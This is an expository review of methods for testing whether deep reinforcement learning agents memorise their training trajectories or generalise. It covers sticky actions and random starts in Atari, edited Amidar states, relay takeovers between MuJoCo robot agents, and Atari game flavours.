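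Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and DQN on five games for 50 million frames. They then repeated the training with *sticky actions*, a setting in which the game sometimes repeats the previous action in place of the chosen one, here with a probability of 0.25. The scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of training:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
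|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic versions of Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN. Machado and colleagues report that, under a different protocol, it had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. A high score on the old benchmark therefore did not show whether an agent had learned to play or had only searched for a good sequence of actions to replay.

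In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) reports that pressing "up" on every frame earns about 65% of the best possible score, so an agent can earn most of that score without seeing the cars. The Brute scored poorly in Freeway apparently because its search failed to find even this simple sequence of actions.

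### Random starts

DeepMind's 2015 version of DQN began each episode with a random number of *no-ops* (actions that do nothing), up to 30. This changes when the agent takes over, so a single stored list of actions may no longer match the game's timing.

How much this matters depends on the game. In the invented game, a wait of up to seven steps would not make the list agent miss any balls, because it makes its moves early in each fall, but a wait of eight steps would make it miss the second ball. Machado and colleagues note that no-ops have no effect in Freeway. According to *Environments*, part of the Farama Foundation's ALE documentation, the screen in Breakout stays frozen until the player presses "fire", so no-ops before then can matter only through hidden counters.

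The game is also still deterministic after a no-op start, so an agent like the Brute can store a separate trajectory for each of the 30 or so possible starts and still do well. No-op starts don't affect the table agent.

Hausknecht and Stone tried a much longer wait of up to 499 no-ops, about eight seconds of play. They compared two agents whose networks were evolved instead of trained with Q-learning. The memorising agent evolved in fully deterministic games, and the randomised agent evolved with a random action 0.5% of the time. They tested both in 61 games and rescaled the scores to combine them across games. The random starts changed the memorising agent's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way, but they also hurt the randomised agent badly.

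Hausknecht and Stone concluded that this kind of randomness may be too harsh. Alternatively, the randomised agent may itself have come to depend on the usual start, since half a percent of random actions may not have taken it far from its normal route. Eight idle seconds can also leave the player in a worse position, so the drop alone does not show which explanation is right. Telling them apart would require comparing the randomised agent with one trained from the delayed starts.

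A more varied option is to start the agent from states taken from a person's game, as researchers later did in a study of the maze game Amidar. These *human starts* can differ from the agent's own route in many ways at once. In Ms Pacman, for example, a person will have eaten different pellets. Human starts can expose a network that has fitted only the states along its own route, but only if the network never trained from those starts. Otherwise, an agent like the Brute can store a trajectory for each one. Machado and colleagues also point out that scores from different starts are not comparable. For example, an agent that starts halfway through a game of Pong can't win the full 21 points.

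### Random actions

An experimenter can disturb the agent throughout the episode instead of changing the start. In *epsilon-greedy testing*, the agent takes random actions with a small probability ε, as a DQN does in training. One random move to the left can put the list agent's paddle a column out of place for the rest of the game. Hausknecht and Stone found that an ε of 0.005 drastically reduced the memorising agent's scores.

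Epsilon-greedy testing does not detect the table agent, because when a random action moves the paddle, the agent looks up the right response for the new position. It could therefore pass the test without generalising, contrary to Mnih and colleagues' argument that an agent able to play well with 5% random actions must generalise. Random actions can also penalise a good policy unfairly. In Q\*bert, for example, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life after a single wrong hop over the edge.

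Sticky actions are a gentler disturbance. If the agent chooses action a, the game executes

$$A_t=\begin{cases}a & \text{with probability } 0.75\\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } 0.25\end{cases}$$

where A with subscript t−1 is the action that the game executed on the previous frame. Suppose the agent switches from "left" to "right" and holds "right". The probability that "left" continues for exactly k more frames is 0.25^k × 0.75. (Machado and colleagues print this formula with the two probabilities swapped.) The average delay is a third of a frame, or about six milliseconds. The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* give the reason for choosing 0.25: it was the highest value at which human play-testers noticed no lag.

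A repeat matters only when the agent changes its action. The list agent changes its action six times, counting the first move, so all of its changes take effect on time with probability 0.75⁶, or about 18%. For a list with 50 changes, the probability is less than one in a million. The Brute's tree has the same weakness, because each unexpected repeat takes the game into a history that the Brute has seen rarely or never. The tracking agent, however, usually has time to correct for a repeat before the ball lands.

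Hausknecht and Stone had already tested a similar method, in which the game randomly repeats the agent's last action. It lowered the memorising agent's score as much as epsilon-greedy testing did and had very little effect on the randomised agent's. They preferred it for this reason, since they thought a good test should lower the scores of memorising agents but not of others. However, this reasoning is sound only if the randomised agent had not memorised anything. Choosing tests this way favours disturbances similar to the ones that agent had evolved with, and would rule out a test that exposed some other kind of memorisation in both agents.

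### Memorising a layout under sticky actions

Sticky actions barely lower the table agent's score, because they change where the paddle is but the balls still fall in columns 5, 2 and 4. Training the table agent with sticky actions would not help either, because no ball would fall in column 1 and the table would still have no entry for it.

Sticky actions in Ms Pacman, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action, may delay a turn, but the maze and the pellets' starting positions stay the same. A network can learn a response to each position in that maze, including those the agent reaches by accident, without computing where the nearest pellet is. The random repeats increase the range of states that the network has to fit. Whether this makes a general rule easier to learn than a collection of local responses has to be tested, and experiments in mazes have found overfitting despite added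 randomness.

DQN's steady scores in the table above show that, unlike the Brute, it doesn't depend on a fixed list of actions, and that it can learn to play in either condition. But Machado and colleagues retrained DQN for the sticky condition, so the two columns describe different trained networks. The scores therefore don't show whether a network trained without sticky actions could cope with them.

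Norton made that second comparison in Breakout, using agents that learn with PPO instead of Q-learning. These agents' convolutional filters keep their random starting values throughout training. Three agents trained without sticky actions scored 221, 351 and 303 in the deterministic game. With sticky actions on, the same agents scored 130, 26 and 26, which is 41% to 93% lower.

These losses suggest that the agents had relied on exact timing, but sticky actions also make Breakout harder for agents of this design. Norton trained other agents while gradually raising the repeat probability to 0.25, apparently with the same random filters as the 351-point agent, and they scored 49 to 63 with sticky actions. It is therefore fairer to compare the 351-point agent's sticky-action score of 26 with about 55 than with 351. The deficit is still clear, but much smaller.

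### High scores without learned features

Researchers also took DQN's scores as a sign that its network had discovered good features for each game. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, tested how far an agent could get with features that people had designed in advance. ("Shallow" in their title means that the learner has no hidden layers, and some of its features encode exactly the relations that a shallow feature leaves out.)

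Their learner divides the screen into tiles and finds *blobs*, connected patches of a single colour. Some features record that a blob of a given colour is in a given tile. Others record the offset between two blobs, such as "a yellow blob three tiles below a red one", wherever the pair appears on the screen. A third set captures movement by comparing the current screen with the one five frames earlier. Every game uses the same set of about 115 million possible features, most of which never occur. Training adjusts only the weights, one for each feature and action, using Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning whose targets use the next action the agent takes instead of the best one.

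Liang and colleagues trained this learner 24 times on each of the 49 games in DeepMind's 2015 results. Its median run beat DQN's published score in 21 games, and its best run did so in 32. A proper statistical comparison was impossible because DeepMind had published only one run per game, using the best weights found during training. Liang and colleagues judged their learner competitive with DQN but probably slightly worse overall. Machado and colleagues later ran both methods several times on 60 games with sticky actions, and each method did better in the same number of games.

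A high score did not by itself show that a network had learned deep features of a game. Machado (2016), in *The Success of DQN in Shallow RL*, attributes much of DQN's performance to its architecture's built-in assumptions that a pattern means the same thing anywhere on the screen, that movement matters, and that objects are small. Norton's agents, which used a different algorithm, support a similar point. They scored 221 to 351 in deterministic Breakout without learning any convolutional filters. Their later layers did learn, however, so these scores provide little evidence about whether the agents computed relations between objects.

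The linear experiments also provide some evidence against memorisation. An older feature set recorded pairs of colours at fixed positions, much as a network that had memorised layouts might. After 5,000 episodes of Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a linear learner averaged −19.0 with those features and 4.9 with relative offsets. Storing pairs of positions is evidently a slow way to learn Pong, which makes it a little less likely that a DQN with a high score has learned nothing else. But the evidence is weak, because DQN trains for much longer and its hidden layers can combine positions in ways that a linear learner cannot.

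### Current practice

The software library described in *Dopamine* (2018), built for reinforcement learning research, uses sticky actions by default. They usually lowered the scores of both DQN and Rainbow, an improved variant of DQN, but Rainbow stayed ahead. But Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, reports that most implementations still use up to 30 no-ops by default, and recommends that researchers state exactly which version of a game they used.

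The maintained ALE supports both protocols, and the default depends on the interface. According to the Farama Foundation, its current "v5" environments repeat actions with a probability of 0.25, while the "NoFrameskip-v4" versions, which it calls the most popular, do not repeat them. The foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide* describes a faster interface that runs many games at once and by default uses up to 30 no-ops and no sticky actions.

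Test protocols vary just as much in papers from 2026. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) follows Machado and colleagues' protocol and tests with an ε of 0.001. At that setting, a game of 1,000 decisions has a 37% chance of containing no random action from the agent, so sticky actions provide nearly all the protection against open-loop play. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) combines sticky actions with no-op starts. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), which studies PPO agents, uses sticky actions in some runs but not in others. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), also about policy-gradient methods, reports a sticky-action protocol on 57 games but lists results under the NoFrameskip-v4 names, which have sticky actions off by default, so a game's name in a results table is not enough to identify the test protocol.

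## Can a trained agent continue from states its own policy never reaches?

Random starts and sticky actions usually take an agent only a short distance from its normal route. A harder test is to start the agent in a state its own policy would never reach and let it play on.

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a DQN in the Atari game Amidar. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) tested it with simulated robots. In both studies, high-scoring agents often failed soon after they took over.

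### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Witty and colleagues sort the states of a game by whether and how an agent can reach them. *On-policy states* are those the agent reaches with more than some tiny probability when it follows its own policy from the normal start. *Off-policy states* are those the agent's policy does not reach from that start but some other policy could. *Unreachable states* are valid states that no policy can reach from the normal start.

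In the invented three-ball game, the balls always fall in columns 5, 2 and 4. The tracking agent reaches the state "ball and paddle both in column 5", so that state is on-policy. "Ball in column 5, paddle in column 1" is off-policy, because a different player could have moved the paddle left. A ball in column 1 is unreachable, because the player cannot affect where the balls fall. It is still a valid state, because the rules determine what happens next. A screen of random pixels is not a state of the game, and Witty and colleagues do not expect an agent to play from one.

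They then define success for each kind of state. An agent has high *repetition* performance if, in every on-policy state,

$$|\hat v(s)-v_\pi(s)|<\delta \quad\text{and}\quad v^*(s)-v_\pi(s)<\beta$$

where v̂(s) is the agent's estimate of the return from state s, v_π(s) is the return it actually goes on to get, and v\*(s) is the best return that any policy could get. The tolerances δ and β are small. If the agent estimates 10, collects 7 and could have collected 12, its estimate is off by 3 and its play falls short by 5. *Interpolation* applies the same two conditions to off-policy states, and *extrapolation* applies them to unreachable states. Both use action values in place of state values and cover every available action, so the agent also has to price moves it would not choose and play well after them.

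Ordinary benchmark scores measure repetition, which Witty and colleagues call the weakest of the three. Interpolation is more demanding but does not rule out memorisation. The table agent in the invented game interpolates perfectly but fails at the first ball in column 1. Witty and colleagues make the same argument about a Q-learning agent that keeps its estimates in a table. With enough exploration, it could fill in every reachable entry correctly, but few people would say it had generalised.

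Off-policy states also have a practical drawback. An evaluator without the training records cannot tell whether the agent already visited the chosen states while exploring during training, whereas unreachable states are certain to be new to the agent.

Witty and colleagues also considered holding back some of an agent's recorded steps as a test set. They decided against it because this would test only how well the network uses data the agent has already collected, so an agent that had explored only a small part of the game could pass.

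### The Amidar experiment

In Amidar, the player fills the line segments of a grid by walking along them. Filling a segment earns points, and touching any of the five enemies ends the episode. The enemies follow a fixed timetable, so their positions depend only on how much time has passed.

Witty and colleagues built a copy of the game, called Intervenidar, in which an experimenter can fill or add segments and move the player or the enemies. Their baseline agent was a DQN with three common improvements: the Double DQN loss, a *dueling* architecture (which estimates the value of a state separately from the relative merit of each action) and *prioritised replay* (which draws steps with large errors from the buffer more often). The agent received the usual four greyscale frames and clipped rewards, and its training reward levelled off after about 50 million actions.

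In the simplest demonstration, filling one of the 88 segments before the episode began cut the trained agent's reward roughly tenfold, even though the player started slightly closer to finishing the level.

Researchers had already shown that tiny, carefully chosen changes to the pixels can fool a network. Witty and colleagues' change was different, because they did not search for one that would do damage, and a filled segment has an ordinary meaning in the game. To find out how typical the result was, they ran eight kinds of test:

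| Kind of state | Test | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | Human starts | The agent takes over partway through a person's game |
| Off-policy | Agent swaps | The agent takes over partway through another DQN's game |
| Off-policy | Random actions | The agent plays normally, takes 10 or 20 random actions, then resumes |
| Unreachable | Enemy shift | One enemy starts 1 to 20 steps further along its path |
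| Unreachable | Enemy removal | Between one and four enemies are missing |
| Unreachable | Added segment | The grid has one extra vertical segment in a random place |
| Unreachable | Filled segments | Between one and four segments are already full |
| Unreachable | Random player start | The player starts in a random free place, not right beside an enemy |

In the off-policy tests, the handover or the random actions came after 100 to 900 steps, in increments of 100. For the human starts, four people played 30 games each, and Witty and colleagues took nine states from each of 75 of these games, for a total of 675 starting points. For the agent swaps, they used DQNs with a smaller network or more random exploration, hoping they would play differently enough from the agent under test.

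The edits in the unreachable tests all came before the first move. Such a start must be new to the agent because the unedited game is deterministic and always begins the same way, as Witty, Lee and colleagues explain in *Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter workshop version of the study. Later states need not be new. For example, if the player walks along a segment that was already full, the board may again look as it did in training.

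The experiments used two measurements. *Total accumulated reward* is the sum of the rewards the agent collects after the test begins. *Value estimate error* is the difference between the estimated and the actual return:

$$\mathrm{VEE}_\pi(s)=\hat v(s)-v_\pi(s)$$

A positive error means that the agent's estimate was too high. The error is useful when a state offers little reward to any agent, because an agent that collects nothing there may still be playing well, and an estimate near zero would be correct.

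As a control, Witty and colleagues trained a separate benchmark agent in each of the five edited games. These agents earned 94% of the baseline agent's reward with an added segment, 90% with random player starts, 77% with filled segments and 74% with a shifted enemy. An agent trained with any one of those four changes can therefore still earn most of the baseline reward.

The benchmark agent for enemy removal reached only 14%. A game with fewer enemies should be easier, so training probably failed, although Witty and colleagues do not explain the figure. This makes the enemy-removal test hard to interpret, because an agent could beat the benchmark and still play very badly.

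### What went wrong after the changes

The baseline agent did worst with filled segments and random player starts. In these episodes, Witty and colleagues saw the player mostly standing still, often until an enemy ended the episode before the player had crossed a single segment.

This is strong evidence that the policy depended on details of the training states, but not that the agent had memorised a trajectory, because an agent replaying its old route would have kept walking. In Amidar, the network seems to have computed poor action values for unfamiliar screens. Annasamy and Sycara's Ms Pacman agent did continue with its old moves when a new pellet appeared, so changes to a maze game can produce two kinds of failure.

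From the normal start, the errors in the agent's value estimates were small and scattered evenly around zero. In off-policy and unreachable states, the agent always overestimated the return, and its errors were largest in the conditions where it earned the least reward. Witty and colleagues inferred that an agent's ability to choose good actions is related to its ability to value states correctly.

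Their inference may be right, but the correlation is weak support for it because the error depends on the reward. Suppose the agent estimates a return of 10 in every test. If it collects 10, the error is 0, and if it collects 1, the error is 9. The error rises as the reward falls, even though the estimate never changes. Witty and colleagues also divided each average error by the reward in the same condition, which exaggerates the pattern. The result does show that the estimates did not fall as far as the returns did.

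They also compared the network's last-layer activations in the edited games with its activations on training states. The activations in the two tests with the worst results were the furthest from any in training. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their network had not registered the extra pellet, but the Amidar network clearly registered the filled segments, since they moved its activations a long way. It lacked a representation that places a board with one more filled segment close to the same board without it, at least when the best move is the same for both.

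Witty and colleagues point out that a network could also fail by giving nearly identical activations to states that require different moves. A test that flags only distant activations would miss this failure.

### Shorter training, smaller networks and random beginnings

If the agent had overfitted, the standard remedies for overfitting ought to help. Witty and colleagues tried three kinds, each adapted from supervised learning.

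They tested saved copies of the baseline agent from after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million actions. Longer training raised the reward from the normal start but slightly reduced generalisation. More data usually helps in supervised learning, but here the extra data came from an agent that was settling into a policy, so it did not necessarily add variety.

Witty and colleagues also shrank the network in three ways, and halving the fully connected layers improved generalisation the most. Removing the last convolutional layer helped too, particularly in the tests with changed enemies. Smaller fully connected layers may have less capacity to learn responses to particular layouts, but they did not look inside the smaller networks to check.

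The most effective change was to begin every training episode with random actions. An agent trained with 50 of them earned nearly twice the baseline agent's reward from human starts and in all the edited games. When an enemy was shifted, the agent earned almost as much reward as the benchmark agent that had trained on that change. The random actions probably helped because the enemies follow a fixed timetable. After 50 random actions, the enemies have moved on by 50 steps, while the player has wandered to an arbitrary place nearby. Training therefore includes many combinations of player and enemy positions that a normal start would never produce.

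These comparisons are limited because Witty and colleagues describe a single agent for each variation, and DQNs trained with different random seeds can differ considerably. The near-doubling from random starts appeared across many tests and is hard to dismiss, but the effect of longer training was small and might disappear with a few more seeds. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2021) later published a version of the study under the same title in *Applied AI Letters*, and its abstract still concludes that DQNs make poor decisions in states only slightly different from on-policy ones.

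### Better generalisation without more reusable layers

An agent might generalise well because its network has learned better features. To test this, Witty and colleagues froze each agent's convolutional layers and retrained only the fully connected layers for 25 million steps. The retraining used a modified game in which enemies chose their moves according to the track around them instead of following the timetable.

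The agents trained with random starts generalised better than the baseline agent, but were not consistently better after this retraining. Witty and colleagues contrast this result with research on computer vision, where networks that generalise well also tend to have features that transfer well to new tasks.

However, the test covers only part of the network. Witty and colleagues retrained the fully connected layers, which mostly determine whether a network has memorised pairs of positions or computes relations between distant objects. The random beginnings could therefore have greatly improved the original fully connected layers without affecting the test's result.

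The experiment also needed a comparison with untrained convolutional layers, because Norton's PPO agents learned to play Breakout with such layers. The transfer result gives little reason to think that convolutional features explain the better generalisation, and it doesn't show whether features in later layers do.

### Enemies that leave their usual paths

Enemies in Amidar move on a fixed timetable, which makes another kind of memorisation possible. An agent can avoid them by learning where they will be at each moment, without responding to nearby enemies.

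Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Toybox* with an editable version of the game. They took an agent trained with the timetable and gave the enemies three other ways of moving: a regular bouncing pattern, random turns at junctions, and random turns until the player came into view, followed by a chase. Changing how the enemies move was necessary because an enemy on a timetable, if moved by hand, jumps to its next scheduled place one step later. The agent had learned with A2C, which is not a Q-learning method.

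The agent still made progress early in each game, because the enemies started far away. When Tosch and colleagues placed the enemies close to the player, the agent did surprisingly well at first. It was using the game's jump button at the start, which lets the player pass enemies. Once they disabled the jump, the player died quickly under every kind of enemy movement except the timetable. They suggested that the agents had memorised the enemies' paths instead of learning to avoid enemies.

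The failure against randomly moving enemies is the most informative, since those enemies do not hunt the player. But disabling the jump also removed a move the agent had learned to rely on, and Tosch and colleagues did not train an agent against the new enemies to show what score was possible, so memorised paths are a good explanation of the result but not the only one.

Their experiments in Breakout were more encouraging. A PPO agent started games with the ball travelling at each of 72 angles, 5° apart. It had probably never met most of these angles at the start of a game, but it coped with nearly all of them. It scored nothing with horizontal balls, which bounce from side to side forever and never reach a brick. With some vertical balls, it kept hitting the ball with the exact centre of the paddle and made no progress.

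Tosch and colleagues also removed all but one brick from a column of the wall to see whether the agent would aim for the last brick and open a tunnel. The agent kept sending the ball to much the same places, whatever the wall looked like. It had apparently learned to follow the ball from almost any direction but not to aim at particular bricks. So whether an agent generalises may depend on which object changes, even within one game.

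### Taking over from another agent

Lan and colleagues took their test states from the successful episodes of other agents, as Witty and colleagues had done in their agent swaps. This avoids a possible objection to edited states, that the agent will never meet them. Lan and colleagues call the method *relay evaluation*, because one agent plays the first part of an episode and another takes over.

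They used four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which an agent makes a robot run by controlling its joints. Humanoid has a human-like body, Walker2d has two legs, Hopper has one and Ant has four. The agent receives measurements of the robot's body instead of pixels, and its actions are continuous instead of chosen from a short list, so none of the agents was a DQN. SAC and TD3 do learn a Q-function from bootstrapped targets, but a separate actor network picks the action. PPO learns its policy directly. The fourth algorithm was a variant of PPO designed to withstand small errors in what the agent observes.

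Lan and colleagues trained ten agents with each algorithm on each task, 160 in all. Each agent first played 200 episodes, of which the researchers kept the 100 with the highest returns and drew five states from each. Another agent then had to continue from these states for 500 steps. It failed if the simulator ended the episode before then, usually because the robot had fallen over.

The agents that produced the states almost never failed from them, which shows that a good continuation existed. The table gives the percentage of failures when agents continued from their own states and when they took over from other agents trained with the same algorithm:

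| Robot | SAC, own states | SAC, takeover | TD3, own states | TD3, takeover | PPO, own states | PPO, takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9 | 38.0 | 0.6 | 60.5 | 3.9 | 81.6 |
| Walker2d | 0.8 | 26.9 | 0.3 | 36.9 | 0.0 | 70.1 |
| Hopper | 0.4 | 32.6 | 0.5 | 19.8 | 0.9 | 56.5 |
| Ant | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

The PPO agents on Humanoid failed on 81.6% of the states from other PPO agents, even though the agents differed only in their random seeds. Ant was much easier, probably because a four-legged robot is hard to knock over. Failure rates also varied widely between agents. The standard deviation for SAC on Humanoid was 34 percentage points, so some SAC agents must have taken over quite reliably. Agents trained to be robust to observation errors still failed on 77.0% of the Humanoid states from other agents trained the same way.

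The simulator's rule for ending an episode might have been too strict, so Lan and colleagues also let the robots continue after a fall and counted only very low returns as failures. SAC agents on Humanoid still collected fewer than 500 points in 31% of the runs they took over from other SAC agents. A normal run of that length earns about 2,800.

Most failures came within 100 steps of the handover. Lan and colleagues saw that each SAC agent kept its balance by holding the upper body in a particular posture, which differed between agents. An agent taking over therefore had to move the robot from one posture to another while it was running. A map of the states visited by six Humanoid agents showed almost no overlap, even between agents trained with the same algorithm.

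Lan and colleagues concluded that the agents may have memorised a small set of actions for a limited number of states, instead of learning a general skill such as keeping the robot balanced. The failures show that the agents' competence was narrow, but they don't establish memorisation, because an agent could respond sensibly to its own wobbles and still be unable to recover from another agent's stride. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the agent's movements after the handover with those in its old trajectories.

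### Practising from old states

A good continuation exists from every test state, but one agent may not be able to manage all of them. Perhaps a network of this size can master only one style of running. Lan and colleagues tested whether better training could produce an agent that takes over reliably.

They first trained a set of helper SAC agents and saved states from the helpers' good episodes. When they then trained the main agent, about 90% of its episodes began from one of these states. With eight helpers, the failure rate on Humanoid fell from 38.0% to 11.4%. With only one, it rose instead to 55.7%, perhaps because the agent had overfitted to that helper's episodes.

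*Self-trajectory augmentation* (STA) avoids the computation needed to train many extra agents by using states from the agent's own past. An agent moves differently early in training than it does later, so its old states can substitute for states from other agents. STA saves a state if the agent collected a good reward over the next 50 steps, which suggests that the robot was not about to fall. About 90% of episodes then begin from a saved state and last only 100 steps. To choose the state, the program draws five saved ones at random and takes the one with the lowest estimated value under the agent's current Q-function.

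The table compares the two methods with ordinary SAC. The figures are percentages of failed takeovers.

| Robot and previous agent | SAC | SAC with 16 helpers | STA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, from SAC | 38.0 | 13.2 | 5.8 |
| Humanoid, from robust PPO | 83.8 | 58.1 | 25.2 |
| Walker2d, from SAC | 26.9 | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| Hopper, from SAC | 32.6 | 2.6 | 9.8 |

STA used the same three million steps as ordinary SAC, whereas the method with 16 helpers needed 17 times as many. STA did not lower the agents' returns from the normal start. Lan and colleagues tuned one setting separately for each robot, which makes STA's results look slightly better. With the setting they used for Humanoid, STA failed on 14.1% of the Hopper states instead of 9.8%.

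Choosing difficult states mattered. When STA picked a saved state at random instead of the lowest-value state out of five, it failed on 19.7% of the Humanoid states from SAC agents.

Lan and colleagues also tested whether keeping all the old data was enough. They trained SAC with a replay buffer large enough to hold every step. It still failed on 34% of the Humanoid states, and on Walker2d it failed more often than ordinary SAC (41% against 27%). A record of an old state contains only the action the agent took at the time and what followed. Restarting the agent from that state shows what happens under its current policy, including the mistakes it would make now.

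These results show that the takeovers were possible and that the algorithm could learn them. The ordinary agents failed because of what they had practised. It is less clear whether the STA agents learned a general skill of balancing or only practised in a much wider range of states. Lan and colleagues favour the first explanation because their map showed many regions of the strangers' states that the STA agent's saved states did not cover. But the map reduces hundreds of measurements to two dimensions, so apparent gaps in it are only weak evidence.

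### Do the agent's estimates give a warning?

STA relies on low values to find difficult states, but in Amidar the DQN's values were too high in every unfamiliar condition, so the two results can look contradictory.

On Humanoid, the SAC agents' average estimate was 590 on their own states. On states from other SAC agents, it was 305 where the takeover succeeded and 103 where it failed, so the estimates gave some information about whether the agent would fall. They would still be a poor way to predict a fall from an individual state, because the standard deviations (182 and 136) were large relative to the 202-point difference between the averages. On Hopper, the averages for success and failure were 355 and 337, too close for the estimates to be of much use for prediction.

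Lan and colleagues compared value estimates between two groups of states, whereas Witty and colleagues compared each estimate with the return the agent then collected. Both findings could be true of the same agent, because an estimate can fall from 590 to 103 and still be too high if the robot is about to collapse.

The successful takeovers suggest that SAC can also underestimate a state's value. After them, the agents earned about 2,730 points over the next 500 steps, close to their usual 2,830, but the value estimates were only about half as high as on the agents' own states. These estimates were too low if those on the agents' own states were roughly right. The SAC values seem to depend partly on how dangerous a state is and partly on how unfamiliar it is, and nobody has shown that the same is true of a DQN's values.

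More exploration cannot correct bad value estimates for states that no policy can reach during training. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) makes this point about scenes that combine familiar objects in new ways. If no training scene includes a particular combination, exploring more or recording more episodes will not reach it. The paper illustrates the problem on a roundabout task with an offline Q-learning method, which learns only from recorded data, and proposes using a conditional diffusion model instead of collecting more data.

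### Which test for which question?

Relay evaluation and human starts are good ways to test whether an agent can take over from another player. A human or another agent has already continued from the test state, so the state is playable, and the experimenter needs only a simulator that can save and restore a game. A person's game may be close to defeat at handover, which is why Lan and colleagues used only the best episodes. The drawback is that a borrowed state differs from the agent's own states in many ways at once, so the experimenter cannot tell which difference caused a failure.

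The failure rate also depends on which agents supply the states. SAC agents on Humanoid failed on 38.0% of the states from other standard SAC agents but on only 16.6% of those from SAC agents with randomly chosen training settings. Lan and colleagues suggest that some of the agents with random settings ran more slowly and were easier to take over from. Relay scores are therefore comparable only when they use the same set of stranger agents.

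Edited states are better than human starts for finding out which change an agent cannot handle. Witty and colleagues could fill a segment and leave everything else unchanged, which human starts would not allow. However, this method requires an editable copy of the game and a benchmark agent for each edit. The benchmark agent can also fail to learn, as the one for enemy removal probably did.

A few random actions are the cheapest test and need no second player, but they reveal little about extrapolation.

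Researchers have since applied similar ideas to language models, where the "state" is a partly written answer. These models choose words from a learned policy and do not use Q-learning. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) describes a recovery test on 200 questions that all 15 models in the study had answered correctly in all eight attempts. The experimenters inserted a distracting passage into a model's reasoning and let the model continue. One small model, R1-Qwen-1.5B, then averaged 61% accuracy. Its accuracy was lowest, at 44%, when the distraction came at the beginning.

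In *Thinking Seeds* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of a model wrote the first half of an answer and the final version completed it. On difficult mathematics problems, with eight or more attempts, the pair was more likely than the final version alone to produce at least one correct answer. Training had apparently made the final version stop visiting some useful intermediate states. Yang and colleagues then restarted training from the model's older, half-finished answers, much as STA restarts a robot from its old states. For one model, this raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 48.3 to 51.2.

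## Do the policy and its features survive small changes to the game?

Another way to look for memorised play is to change the game slightly and let the trained agent keep playing. An agent that has learned to dodge traffic should still dodge it if the cars change colour or some slow down. Farebrother and colleagues tested DQN this way, using variations built into the Atari games. A research group in Darmstadt has since made its own variations by editing the console's memory during play, and compared the agents with people.

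### Thirteen flavours of four games

Many Atari games have several modes and difficulty settings. A *flavour* is one combination of the two, so m1d0 is mode 1 at difficulty 0, and m0d0 is the default. The ALE includes 48 games with more than one flavour, and these games have 414 flavours in total. The games' designers made the flavours to entertain people, decades before anyone tested learning programs on them. Farebrother and colleagues valued this because it meant no experimenter had shaped the changes, although they did choose which flavours to use.

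The study used 13 flavours of four games. In Freeway, mode 1 adds buses, more vehicles and higher speeds, and mode 4 has vehicles that change speed. Difficulty 1 sends the chicken back to the start after a collision instead of back one lane. In Hero, modes 1 and 2 begin at later levels. In Breakout, mode 12 hides the bricks until the ball hits them. In Space Invaders, mode 1 moves the shields from side to side, mode 9 hides the aliens until a shot hits them, and difficulty 1 widens the player's ship.

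DQN trained for 50 million frames in each default flavour and then played the other flavours without further training. Each score is an average over five runs of 100 episodes. Training and testing both used sticky actions, so any memorisation in these results is a kind that this safeguard does not prevent.

The two controls were a DQN trained from scratch for 50 million frames in the new flavour and a policy that repeats the single best action throughout the game. The table also includes agents trained with regularisation.

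| Flavour | Trained in default | Trained in default, regularised | Trained from scratch | Best single action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway m1d0 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Freeway m1d1 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Freeway m4d0 | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Hero m1d0 | 82 | 117 | 1,425 | 76 |
| Hero m2d0 | 34 | 30 | 326 | 12 |
| Breakout m12d0 | 43.4 | 31.0 | 67.6 | 1.8 |
| Space Invaders m1d0 | 259 | 456 | 754 | 193 |
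| Space Invaders m1d1 | 140 | 146 | 699 | 181 |
| Space Invaders m9d0 | 179 | 290 | 518 | 175 |

The unregularised policy scored below the agent trained from scratch in eight of the nine new flavours, and in the ninth both scored almost nothing. Comparing the policy with a single repeated action shows whether its responses to the screen were still useful. In Breakout, the agent's score fell from 72.5 with visible bricks to 43.4 with hidden ones, but repeating one action scores only 1.8, so the agent was still returning the ball. In Space Invaders with the widened ship, the agent scored less than it would have by repeating one action.

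### Worse than always pressing "up"

In Freeway m1d0, the trained policy scored 0.2, while repeating one action, presumably "up", scored 5.0. The agent would have done better by ignoring the screen, so its learned responses to traffic had become harmful. In m4d0, the policy scored 15.8, twice as much as the fixed action, so some of what it had learned about cars carried over.

The size of the change in m4d0 is unclear. Farebrother and colleagues describe mode 4 in one place as the default game with variable speeds and in another as almost identical to mode 1, which has buses and more vehicles. A fixed action earns 23.0 in the default flavour and only 7.5 in m4d0, so the road must be considerably harder to cross without reacting to traffic.

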